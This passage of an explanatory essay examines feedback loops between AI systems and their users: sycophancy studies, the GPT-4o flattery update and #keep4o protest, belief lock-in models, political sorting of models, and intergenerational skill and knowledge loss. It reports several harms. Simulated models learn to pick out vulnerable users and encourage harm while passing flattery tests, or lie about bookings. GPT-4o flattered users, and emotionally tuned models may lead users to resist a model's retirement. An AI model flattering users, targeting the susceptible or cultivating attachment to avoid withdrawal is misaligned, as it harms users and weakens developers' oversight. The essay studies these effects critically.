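In the drug-use setting, Williams and colleagues also trained the model with mostly sensible users. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from background details and encourage them, while giving nearly everyone else sound advice. It still passed standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

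Remedies worked only partly. Mixing in safety examples made little difference, even when they made up as much as three quarters of the training data. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped. But in the booking setting, the model trained with this filtering stopped lying about the booking and learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

The experiments used small models from 2024 and involved no real people. They are also weak evidence for the feedback view in particular, because the model found users who were already susceptible rather than making them so. One setting came closer to the feedback view. In it, an undecided user asked whether to try something harmful, enjoyed it if the model talked them into it, and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues call that setup unrealistic. They also tried training over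 conversations of up to ten steps, where the theory predicts more influence, but training was too unstable to produce much more harm than with one or two steps.

### The update that flattered users

Less than six months later, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had a similar problem with real users. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to its GPT-4o model. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged them to act on impulse.

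According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI couldn't say how much of the effect came from the ratings alone.

User reactions also influenced OpenAI's decision to release the update. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but users seemed to like it in an A/B test, in which a small number of people try the new version while others keep the old one. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process, and it released the update. It monitored usage and feedback over the following days, and by 28 April it was withdrawing the update. The episode gives some support to critics of the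 feedback view who stress that people push back.

In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This makes sense if users enjoy flattery at first and later tire of it. But it would not help the student who comes to like ready answers. They make her more satisfied in the long term, so training a system to maximise long-term satisfaction would reward it more for changing her in this way.

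The episode shows that users' approval can change a widely used model in a way its maker did not want. But people liked flattery before chatbots existed, so ChatGPT may not have changed what those users approved of.

### The users who got GPT-4o back

The events of August 2025 come closer to showing the whole loop. When GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model on 7 August, OpenAI removed GPT-4o, which had been the default for 451 days. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes one who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. OpenAI had restored access by 13 August, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025) reported.

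*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the protest's first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or something similar, and about 13% described depending on it for work. One person who had used GPT-4o as a creative partner called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business". Many also objected to losing the choice, as they might have with any product they paid for. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they can't show how common these feelings were among users generally.

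It is unclear whether GPT-4o created the preferences that led to its return, because nobody measured what the protesters wanted before they used it. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, cites a study that followed 25 users of the companion app Replika for 12 weeks and found that their attachments generally formed gradually, through continued use. Attachment to GPT-4o may have formed in a similar way, though some of the protesters may have preferred its style from the first day.

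*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports a researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. The model doesn't have to plan this. If one model causes its users to grow attached to it and another doesn't, only the first will have defenders when its maker tries to withdraw it.

OpenAI gave in only partly. According to Wu, it had presented GPT-5 as less likely than GPT-4o to encourage unhealthy emotional reliance. In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the service could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Shortly before that, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some users were making their own replacements.

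The protest also affected later models. OpenAI (2026) said in its retirement announcement that feedback from paying users who preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. By then only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, so a fairly small group of attached users had influenced models that hundreds of millions of people would use. OpenAI doesn't say whether it changed the rewards in training, the written instructions that set the models' tone, or both. It also added settings that let people choose a friendlier style or adjust the warmth. Choosing a setting is more deliberate than giving a thumbs up, but it can also reflect a preference shift.

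This is the best real example so far of the loop that the feedback view describes. The claim that use changed the users is still its weakest part. The influence also passed through managers who knew about it and could have refused, which makes it harder to say nobody was in charge.

### How much do users' reactions count now?

The feedback view would be much weaker if developers stopped training on what users like, and much of current training already doesn't depend on it. Developers reward models for solving mathematics problems with known answers and for writing code that passes tests, and changes in users' tastes don't affect which answers are correct. Developers also write principles for how a model should behave and have other models grade its responses against them, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022. In its May 2025 account, OpenAI lists several criteria for its reward signals,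 including whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's published principles and liked by users.

Where developers do train on human preferences, they have often paid people to compare answers. Gârbacea (2026) points out in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that judgements from a few thousand people can shape models that billions use. This represents everyone poorly, but it separates training from most users' reactions. Williams and colleagues add that paid raters are harder to exploit, because the model usually knows nothing about the person who will judge it. These raters presumably use assistants too, so their tastes could shift along with everyone else's, though the shift would take longer to show up in a model.

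None of this protects the student, because a test that checks only the final answer gives full marks to a ready answer and none to a good hint. Training on checkable tasks could therefore favour ready answers even if she never rated anything.

Written principles help only if developers enforce them. OpenAI released the April 2025 update even though its principles already discouraged flattery. It later promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a release, even when A/B tests looked good. If OpenAI keeps that promise, users' immediate reactions will have less influence on what it releases.

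But users can influence models without rating answers. In its A/B tests, OpenAI looks at usage patterns as well as ratings and side-by-side preferences. If it releases whichever of several candidate models people use most, it selects for popularity, even if none of the candidates was trained on user ratings. Complaints matter too. In the January 2026 announcement, OpenAI promised further work on personality and creativity, and on responses that users found preachy or overcautious.

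These documents describe one company and don't specify how much weight each signal gets. They suggest that user reactions now have little influence on whether a model can solve an equation, but considerable influence on its manner, including how warm it is, how readily it agrees and when it refuses. People have no correct answers to check these qualities against, and their standards for them are the most likely to change with what they are used to.

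The connection could become closer if models learned continuously from each user, as Gârbacea argues they should, including from how people edit a response or carry on a conversation. This has benefits, since an expert and a beginner need different explanations and a model trained on average preferences may suit neither. Gârbacea acknowledges the risks of manipulation and of fixing people in their current values, but thinks developers can manage them by keeping some safety rules the same for everyone. Such a system would have to tell a person's stable preferences from passing moods. That wouldn't be enough to detect a preference shift, because the student's new liking for ready answers is stable even though the assistant caused it.

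### Following a preference into the next model

To test whether the loop is real, researchers would need to observe both halves of it. They could randomly assign some new users an assistant that mostly gives guided help and others one that mostly gives ready answers. Before starting, and then every three months for a year, everyone would rate the same set of saved responses without knowing which assistant had written them. Because the responses would stay the same, a growing difference between the groups' ratings would show that the assistants had changed people's preferences.

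The researchers would then train two copies of a model identically, except that each would learn from a different group's ratings. If the two copies behaved differently on new requests, changed users would have changed what the model was trained to do. The researchers should run this comparison twice, once with user ratings as the only reward and once with the mixture of rewards that developers use. A difference that appeared only when user ratings were the sole reward would mean that current training largely protects models from changes in their users.

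Li and colleagues warn that an average can hide harm to a group, and that searching for such groups after the fact can produce false findings. The researchers should therefore decide in advance which groups to examine and recruit enough people from each. If only 2% of users are susceptible, as in one of Williams and colleagues' simulations, a trial with 1,000 people would include about 20 of them.

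Outsiders can't do all of this, because only the companies know how they combine their reward signals and which candidate models they rejected after user tests. OpenAI, for example, could use its own records to repeat the training for the April 2025 update with and without the thumbs-up data, and find out how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

Even a clear shift in preferences wouldn't settle which preferences should count. It would help if, at the end of the year, everyone used the other group's assistant for a month, then neither assistant for a month, and then rated the saved responses again. If most of the people who had come to like ready answers went back to preferring guided help, developers would have a good reason to discount the ratings those people gave while using their first assistant. If they still wanted ready answers after trying both, it would be much harder to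 argue that their original preference was the real one.

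## Can the feedback fix the beliefs of a whole population?

If changed users alter a model, the altered model reaches everyone else who uses it. The insurance analyst's opinions could influence a stranger's this way, and the stranger's could influence hers, without either of them knowing. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop will eventually lead a population to false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change. The paper supports the argument with a mathematical model, a simulation and an analysis of real conversations.

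### Counting the same evidence twice

In the mathematical model, one AI system and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity, such as the share of insurance claims that are fraudulent. In each round, the AI and each person make a new measurement with some random error. People don't talk to one another, but they tell the AI their current estimates and how sure they are. The AI combines these reports with its own measurements and broadcasts the result, which people then combine with their own measurements.

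Suppose the analyst's first measurement is 12%. She reports it, and the AI's estimate moves slightly towards 12%. When she sees the AI's broadcast estimate, she takes it as a sign that somebody else has found something similar, but part of it comes from her own measurement. She becomes surer and reports her greater confidence, which the AI treats as new evidence. In the model, neither side has the information it would need to correct for this, which is how much of the other's report it had supplied.

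In the model, trust is a number that multiplies the confidence in someone else's report. At 1, the report counts in full, and at 0.1 it counts for a tenth. The AI's trust in each person's report is λ₁, and each person's trust in the AI's report is λ₂.

To find out when the loop runs away, we can follow one extra unit of confidence in the AI's estimate. Each of the N − 1 people becomes more confident by λ₂ units. When they report back, the AI gains λ₁λ₂ units from each of them, or (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ in total. If this product is less than 1, each echo is weaker than the one before. If it is more than 1, each echo is stronger. The threshold is therefore (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1. With one AI and 100 people, N is 101:

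| Trust on both sides | Confidence that returns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 100 × 0.09 × 0.09 = 0.81 | Beliefs converge on the truth |
| 0.12 | 100 × 0.12 × 0.12 = 1.44 | Beliefs settle on a confident error |

With trust at 0.09, the original unit of confidence and all its echoes add up to about 5.3 units. The group overcounts its evidence by a limited amount, so new measurements can still correct old ones. With trust at 0.12, a unit of confidence from the first round grows to about 38 units after ten trips around the loop. This growth is exponential, while people's own measurements accumulate at a steady rate, so the earliest measurements, including their errors, end up determining what everyone believes.

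### How much trust, and how large an error?

A trust of 0.12 sounds like healthy scepticism, and the threshold falls as the number of people grows. With a million users, trust just above 0.001 on both sides would be enough to cross it. But Qiu and colleagues warn that people tend to lower their trust as a group grows, which may offset the lower threshold. They note that a poll of five million people may influence a reader less than a private talk with five friends.

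This caveat could change the conclusion. If the AI divides a total weight of 1 equally among all its users, λ₁ falls as fast as the number of users rises, and the product is λ₂. The loop then runs away only if people trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Some people may do so on some subjects, but this is a much stronger condition than the one in the table.

A confident error can also be small. Qiu and colleagues prove that, above the threshold, the shared belief has no chance of settling exactly on the truth, but this result does not determine how far away it settles. In the example with 100 people, early errors largely cancel out, and the model's equations imply a typical final error less than a tenth the size of the error in one person's single measurement. Lock-in would do more harm if the first reports shared a mistake, or if the truth changed after everyone had become certain.

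### Would outside evidence break the loop?

People in the model already receive independent evidence in every round, and above the threshold it doesn't correct their beliefs. A fact-checker who kept supplying more evidence would fail for the same reason. Fact-checking would help if it made people trust the AI less. If the 100 people cut their trust from 0.12 to 0.08 after seeing some of the AI's mistakes, the product would fall to 0.96 and their beliefs would converge on the truth again.

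Real people sometimes adjust their trust in this way. Someone who drives to a closed shop because an assistant said it was open has a reason to trust the assistant less. The model is therefore a better guide to beliefs that people rarely get to test, such as whether prison deters crime. AI systems can also learn from sources that don't depend on users' opinions, such as computer-checked proofs. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge both effects but leave open how strongly these effects counteract the loop.

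Another remedy is to stop the double counting. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the term "correlation neglect" for treating agreement between two sources as independent confirmation when they share information. This is a different mistake from trusting the AI too much, and *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) represents the two separately in a mathematical model. The analyst could judge the AI's reliability correctly and still overlook that its answer rests on the same reports as hers. Knowing where the answer came from might help her notice the overlap, but a warning that AI makes mistakes wouldn't.

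In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models to respond to the number of separate observations instead of the number of reports. After eight retellings of old evidence, these models' estimates had drifted about 90% less than those of models with ordinary training, and still responded to new observations. But the prompts stated which reports were based on which others. A user who repeats something she read in a chatbot's answer doesn't label it, and she may not remember where she read it.

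### A hundred simulated believers

To test whether the loop also works with beliefs expressed in words, Qiu and colleagues had a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, play 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. One topic was whether a falling population would be good for future generations. In each round, the simulated people consulted an authority they believed to be an expert. The authority was the same language model, and the only information it had was the group's current opinions.

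Opinions converged on all four topics. In the debate over whether the US judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier, opinions began in two camps, with an average near the middle of a scale from 0 to 1. After 200 rounds, nearly everyone was close to 0.9. The other topics also ended near one end of the scale, and the pattern held across eight runs.

The simulation shows that a group can become more uniform by consulting a source that only repeats the group's own views, but it is weak evidence about real people. The researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence about the topics that they could have used to resist the consensus. One language model also played every part, so its own biases may have made their opinions more alike.

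### What changed in real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations. The conversations came from 167,062 people who used a website offering access to early GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models over about a year. The researchers extracted the concepts in each conversation and arranged them in a tree, with specific concepts on the branches and broad categories near the trunk. Two concepts count as very different if their branches meet only near the trunk. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

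If the loop narrows people's thinking, the concepts in their messages should become less diverse over time. The diversity of value-related concepts fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers included all concepts, diversity fell among users of both models. They suggest that some users may have been discovering more of what a chatbot could do, which would counteract any narrowing.

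The researchers then looked at the dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. On their main measure, the trend in diversity turned downward at all three switches they could examine. Results for the last GPT-3.5 update were less consistent. On one alternative measure the trend turned upward, though not significantly, and on several others the downward turn could have been chance.

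Changes in who used the website could explain some of this. A new version might attract programmers or drive away people who liked to discuss religion, which would change the average message even if no individual changed. Qiu and colleagues reply that the mix of users normally changes gradually, whereas the trends changed at particular dates. This is a reasonable argument against gradual changes in the mix as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out a sudden change, such as when a school term ends or a new version brings in different users.

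Following the same people over time is a better check. The researchers did this for the most active 1% of users, allowing for differences in language, message length and other factors. Updates were associated with lower diversity on all six measures, but the result was statistically significant on only two, and fell just short on the main measure (p = 0.07). This makes it less likely that a change in who was using the system explains the whole drop in diversity, but the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

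Even a real fall in the diversity of conversations would not establish lock-in, because people who ask a chatbot about fewer moral questions may hold the same variety of opinions as before. The study also doesn't trace what the new versions learned from users, so the fall could have a cause other than a feedback loop. For example, conversations could narrow because an updated model refuses more requests.

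### People who caught an AI's bias

Experiments can follow a bias from people into an AI system and back. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), 50 people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

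The classifier exaggerated the bias because the answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with a 3% tilt towards "sad", its bias stayed at 3%. When they trained it on random answers with the same tilt, it labeled every group sad. When the answers contain no other pattern, a classifier predicts them best by always giving the more common one.

New participants then judged 300 groups of faces. After each judgement, they saw another answer for the same group and could change their own. The researchers varied both the source of that answer and what they told participants about it. The last column shows participants' first judgements, before they saw the other answer.

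| Actual source | What people were told | "More sad" in the last block |
|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 61.4% |
| AI | Human | 55.3% |
| Human | AI | 54.6% |
| Human | Human | No significant rise (51.5% on average) |

Those who knowingly worked with the AI had started at 49.9%. They had learned its bias and were not merely copying its answers, since they gave their first judgement before seeing the AI's. They also changed their minds in 33% of disagreements with the AI, compared with 11% of disagreements with another person. Both the AI's stronger bias and its reputation contributed.

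In another experiment, people saw pictures of financial managers made by the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. Afterwards, they chose a white man as the most likely financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. The rate did not rise in a comparison group that saw abstract patterns.

An accurate AI had the opposite effect. When people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right, working with an always-correct algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Feedback can spread accuracy as well as error. But people weren't good at telling which was happening. They believed the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, when both had influenced them equally.

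These experiments are the best evidence that a slight human bias can grow as it passes through an AI system and returns to people. But they covered only one cycle of feedback, without retraining the classifier on responses from the people it had biased. They also didn't test whether the bias lasted. Participants who at first leaned towards "sad" had corrected themselves with practice before the AI was introduced, so they might have done so again after it was removed.

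### When tastes follow the generator

We have to rely on mathematical models to study what happens over many rounds. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that offers users several outputs, learns from the ones they pick, then offers new ones. Meanwhile, users' tastes drift towards whatever the generator usually makes.

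A simplified case shows how quickly one style can take over. Suppose a generator makes pictures in style A 60% of the time and in style B 40% of the time. It shows users two pictures at once, and when the styles differ, users pick A two times in three. If each new generator learns only from the pictures users picked from the previous one, A's share rises to 68%, then 75%, then 81%. This happens even if users' tastes stay fixed. If their tastes also drift towards A, its share will rise faster.

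If tastes are fixed, the style that people prefer always wins, but if tastes drift, more than one outcome is possible. Wei and colleagues prove that any output can take over completely if it starts with a large enough lead in both what the generator produces and what users prefer, which they call "winner lock-in". If B had started far enough ahead, people would have come to prefer it.

The result changes if each round of training also includes a fixed collection of real data. Suppose half of the training pictures come from a collection split evenly between A and B, and users still pick A two times in three. A's share then settles at about 58%, whatever it was at the start. Wei and colleagues prove that even when tastes drift, enough real data leads to a single stable mixture that doesn't depend on the starting point. But whoever chooses the collection has a lasting influence on what the generator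 makes and what people come to like.

### When users divide themselves among models

Wei and colleagues' model has one generator, but people can choose among several AI systems. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes how this choice could produce division. If Democrats and Republicans prefer different AI models, and each model learns from its own users, the models will diverge, which gives users more reason to choose by politics.

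Some evidence supports the first step. In an experiment with 1,884 Americans, Democrats were more likely to choose Claude and Republicans to choose Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, even when the researchers paid for accurate answers. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) found that liberals approved of most models' default answers more than conservatives did, except for Grok's, though this varied by issue. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026), participants could choose a left-leaning or a right-leaning fact-checking bot, and 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning one while 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

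Törnberg and colleagues tested the second step by training pairs of identical models on simulated feedback. One model in each pair learned from a 90% Democratic audience and the other from a 90% Republican one. On 160 political questions that neither had seen in training, the paired models gave different answers 12% of the time for one type of model, 21% for another and 41% for a third. The researchers didn't compare models trained on the same audience, so some of these differences may be random. But in all 15 runs the average difference followed party lines.

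The 90% audiences are far more one-sided than those in today's market. The amount of training also mattered a lot, since with lighter training two of the model types differed on less than 4% of questions.

To combine the two steps, Törnberg and colleagues simulated 5,000 users and four models that started out nearly alike. The models moved apart, and those that began slightly to the left or right nearly always kept their order. When the researchers shuffled the feedback so that each model learned from random users, most of the separation disappeared. The models also didn't separate when users cared little about political fit, or when training kept pulling the models back towards a common starting point. The researchers haven't shown that real users would notice and respond to the differences such feedback creates, so the complete spiral remains a hypothesis.

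### Why one loop unites people and another divides them

All of these loops make a model and its audience more alike. If everybody uses one model, the whole population becomes more uniform. If groups of people use different models, each group becomes more uniform, but the groups grow apart. Whether a population becomes uniform or divided therefore depends largely on how many separate pools of feedback there are.

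There may be more or fewer pools than companies. Two companies that train on similar users may end up with similar models. A single company can also divide its users by adapting its model to each of them. When Törnberg and colleagues trained one model on feedback labelled with the user's party, the model gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to about a fifth of the questions, though another model hardly adapted.

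At the extreme, each person has their own pool. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalised models would only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones. But by their formula, a loop with a single user runs away only if λ₁λ₂ exceeds 1, which requires at least one side to trust the other more than itself. Flattery can also entrench a user's beliefs. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) explains that when a chatbot picks examples to fit a user's theory, they bring her no closer to the truth, because the chatbot would have found examples for any theory she suggested.

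In Tomašev and colleagues' simulations, personal assistants can also create "trust traps". People keep using an assistant as long as it agrees with them, even when their circumstances have changed and the values they share with it no longer serve them well. An assistant that is slow to update its picture of the user makes this worse by pulling them back towards their earlier values.

One way to reduce division is to pool feedback from different groups. In a small test, Törnberg and colleagues gradually replaced each model's own audience with a representative mix of users, and the share of questions on which the two models differed fell from 32% to 4%. But pooling puts everyone in the same feedback loop, so a mistake can spread to the whole population. Someone also has to decide how much each group's feedback should count.

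In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) model this risk. Each person starts with one piece of evidence, then repeatedly averages their beliefs with other people's. People listen mainly to their own group, so the majority already has more influence than its size justifies. An AI that learns from everyone can correct this or make it worse. If the majority is twice as large as the minority and both groups rely on the AI equally, the AI makes the shared belief less accurate whenever it gives the majority more than 80% of the weight, compared with a fair share of 67%.

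Developers won't know exactly how divided a society is or how much each group relies on AI, so Acemoglu and colleagues looked for weights that would help under a wide range of conditions. Such weights exist if the AI updates slowly, but there are practically none if it updates too fast, because it then keeps learning from beliefs it has just influenced.

They also found that several specialised AI systems, each learning from people with first-hand knowledge of a subject, improved beliefs on every subject. Replacing them with one general system made beliefs about at least one subject worse. This is compatible with the case for pooling, because the specialised systems separate people by what they know, as when a system learns about crops from farmers. Pooling avoids separating people by what they would like to hear, as when a system learns about taxes from Republicans. Developers could in principle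 keep the first kind of separation and avoid the second.

Fixed reference data and slower updating involve less of this trade-off because they weaken the feedback loop itself, whether it would have united people or divided them. But they have a different drawback when opinion changes for good reasons. For example, a model anchored to the views of 1950 would have worked against much of the moral progress made since then.

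### Looking for lock-in among real people

An experiment could test the loop directly. Many groups of people would estimate quantities that the researchers know, and would receive new evidence every week for several months. Some groups would use an AI retrained on their own reports. Others would use an AI retrained on reports from people who had no AI, so their own beliefs would not be fed back to them. Halfway through, the researchers would change the true values. If the first groups were more confident in their old answers than the second groups and slower to give them up, the loop would be the likely cause.

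The researchers could also tell some participants how much of the AI's answer came from their own group. If this corrected their confidence, the problem would be double counting, and labelling sources would help. If they stayed just as confident, they probably trusted the AI too much. For political sorting, Törnberg and colleagues suggest letting people choose between the Democratic-trained and Republican-trained models without knowing which is which.

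AI companies could improve on the WildChat analysis by withholding an update from a random half of their existing users for a few months, so that a difference between the halves couldn't come from a change in who used the product. They would also need to compare updates that had learned from recent users with updates that had not, since only the first kind completes the feedback loop. And they would have to ask people what they believe and see whether they change their minds when shown evidence against it, because someone can talk to a chatbot about very few subjects and still have an open mind.

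## Would the changes pass from one generation to the next?

If an analyst has forgotten how to start a report from a blank page, her children won't inherit the loss. All children are born unable to write, and what they can do as adults depends mainly on what other people teach them and what they can look up. Over many generations, it also depends on how human genes change. AI could affect teaching, the information people can look up, and genes, but at very different speeds.

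### What practice brings back

People who lose a skill can often regain it faster than they first acquired it. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus measured a similar effect on himself in experiments published in 1885. He memorised lists of meaningless syllables and later timed how long he took to learn them again. Relearning took about a third less time than the original learning after a day, and about a fifth less after a month. Lists of syllables are very different from insurance reports, but the experiment shows that people can retain some of what they seem to have forgotten.

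There is little evidence on how people recover from dependence on AI. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, point out that early studies found short-term differences between people who used AI and people who didn't, but did not establish a decline that persists once the AI is gone. They know of no record that follows people over many years of heavy use. The experienced doctors in the Norwegian colonoscopy trial did about as well a few months after giving up AI as before they started using it, which could mean that they lost no skill or that they recovered it quickly. The best guess is that people who once had a skill would regain much of it if they had time to practise.

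Recruits who never learned the skill have nothing to recover. They can still learn it as adults, but they would need someone to teach them.

### Running out of teachers

Suppose an insurance company employs 20 analysts who each stay for 40 years, so that one retires every two years. From now on, every replacement relies on AI and never learns to write a report alone. After 20 years, ten analysts can still write one alone, and after 40 years none can. For most of that time the company may not notice the loss, because anyone who gets stuck can ask an older colleague.

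A few remaining experts could rebuild the skill quickly. If only one were left and each expert could train three colleagues every five years, the company would have four experts after five years, 16 after ten and all 20 before fifteen. But if the last expert has already retired, the company has to hire a teacher from elsewhere or work from written instructions, which may leave out tacit knowledge, the know-how that experts find hard to put into words.

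A profession could also pass on less skill without any fall in the number of trainees. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models an economy in which people spend one period as novices and the next as experts. Each novice works for one expert and becomes exactly as skilled as that expert. The best experts train several novices each, so their methods spread and the economy grows.

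Then machines take over some of the novices' routine tasks. The best experts need fewer novices for each project, so some novices go to less skilled experts who previously couldn't afford to hire any. Output rises immediately because the machines are more productive and more experts are in business. But more novices now learn from weaker experts and later become weaker mentors, so growth can slow. Novices would like to pay for a place with a better mentor, but they have no savings, and banks won't lend to them because a skill can't be repossessed. They can offer only their labour, which the machines have made less valuable.

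The effect reverses if AI saves experts so much supervision time that they take on more projects and train more novices. Ide thinks the early evidence better fits the pessimistic case, since junior workers in occupations exposed to AI have fared worse than others. Press reports also describe graduates joining mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them, but these reports are anecdotal, and the employment studies haven't followed displaced juniors to their next jobs.

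AI might replace some of the missing mentors, since Go professionals seem to have learned from programs that play better than they do. But recruits may seldom ask an AI assistant to teach them if it will write their reports for them, much as the Tennessee pupils seldom consulted their AI tutor.

### Fewer people adding to what everyone knows

A programmer who couldn't fix an error used to ask on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, and the reply stayed there for the next person with the same problem. Now she can ask an AI assistant in private. In 2024, Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared Stack Overflow with similar sites in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less capable at the time. Activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% relative to these sites within six months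 of ChatGPT's release. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites this work and a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and write less about subjects for which ChatGPT is a good substitute.

Many of the questions that programmers no longer post may already have had answers, so a drop in questions doesn't necessarily mean a loss of knowledge. New problems are more worrying, because when a programmer solves one with an assistant's help, other programmers can't read the conversation, though the company that runs the assistant may learn from it.

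Acemoglu and colleagues built a mathematical model of how such a decline could continue across generations. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own case. A doctor, for instance, needs to understand how diseases work and what is wrong with a particular patient. People make the effort to learn because it helps with their own case, but their learning also adds to the general knowledge that others use.

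An AI system then offers accurate advice about each case. People sensibly put in less effort, and at first they make better decisions. But they also add less to general knowledge, which goes out of date as the world changes.

The model measures general knowledge by its precision, X, which is higher when people's estimates are less uncertain. If one generation adds an amount a, and change in the world then adds s to the uncertainty, the next generation inherits a precision X′ given by

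1/X′ = 1/(X + a) + s.

If, for example, X = 4, a = 1 and s = 0.05, then 1/5 + 0.05 = 0.25, so X′ is also 4 and the stock holds steady. If each generation added half as much, the stock would settle at about 2.9. If nobody added anything, it would halve in five generations and keep falling.

In the full model, effort also depends on the stock of general knowledge. When the stock is small, understanding one's own case is less useful, so people try less and the stock shrinks further. Whether this decline stops depends on how strongly people respond to the reward for learning. When very little knowledge is left, halving the stock reduces the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. A small stock recovers if a 1% fall in the reward cuts effort by less than 4%, because people's effort then falls more slowly than the effort needed. If the cut is more than 4%, the stock shrinks to nothing.

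In the first case there is no trap, but more accurate AI still leaves people with less general knowledge, and beyond some level of accuracy it makes them worse off overall. In the second case, society's stock of general knowledge settles at a high level if it starts above a tipping point and collapses if it starts below it. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and if AI is accurate enough, the high level disappears and knowledge collapses wherever it starts.

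That second case requires people to respond very strongly to the reward. A 10% fall would have to reduce their effort by about a third. Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate how strongly people respond, but they note that rules such as a minimum number of years of medical training keep effort from falling too far.

A complete collapse also depends on AI adding nothing to general knowledge. This assumption already fails in fields such as mathematics, where AI systems find new results and computers can check the proofs. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI contribute a fixed amount, general knowledge could still fall far, but never to zero.

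Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations are identical and never overlap, and that everyone in it cares about the same things. She argues that a more realistic population would change the results. The equation seems to support her, because people who study a subject for love, whatever AI can do, would add a fixed amount to the stock, as AI does. In the example above, if they alone kept adding a tenth of the original amount, the stock would settle at about 1.4, roughly a third of where it began. That would be a severe decline, but later generations would have something to build on.

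### How fast genes could change

Genetic change is much slower. Suppose a gene variant helps people thrive in a world full of AI, and it makes up 1% of the copies of that gene in the population, a ratio of 1 to 99 with the other variants. If it leaves 1% more copies in each generation than the other variants do, the ratio grows by 1% each time. To make up 99% of the copies, it must reach 99 to 1, a 9,801-fold increase. That takes about 920 generations, or some 25,000 years. Even with a 10% advantage, which would be extremely large, it takes about 96 generations, or 2,600 years.

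To spread, a variant also has to lead its carriers to have more surviving children. A variant that made people better at catching an AI's mistakes would not spread if it helped them get promoted but did not lead them to have more children.

The average of a trait that depends on thousands of variants can change sooner, because each variant needs to become only slightly more or less common. Suppose half of the variation in such a trait is heritable, and parents on average score 0.02 standard deviations above their generation's mean. The next generation's mean then rises by 0.01 standard deviations. At that rate, the mean would rise by only 0.1 standard deviations in ten generations. Any large change in people's abilities within the next century will therefore come from what they learn.

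Some biologists nonetheless think AI could alter human evolution. In Live Science's *AI could shrink our brains, evolutionary biologist predicts*, Rob Brooks describes his 2024 paper in *The Quarterly Review of Biology*, which asks how living among many different AI systems might affect human evolution. Most predictions instead pit all of humanity against a single AI. One possibility is that human brains would shrink, since a brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest and selection could favour a smaller one if machines did some of its work. But where food is plentiful, it is hard to see why saving that energy would lead to more children.

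### Could people and AI evolve as a unit?

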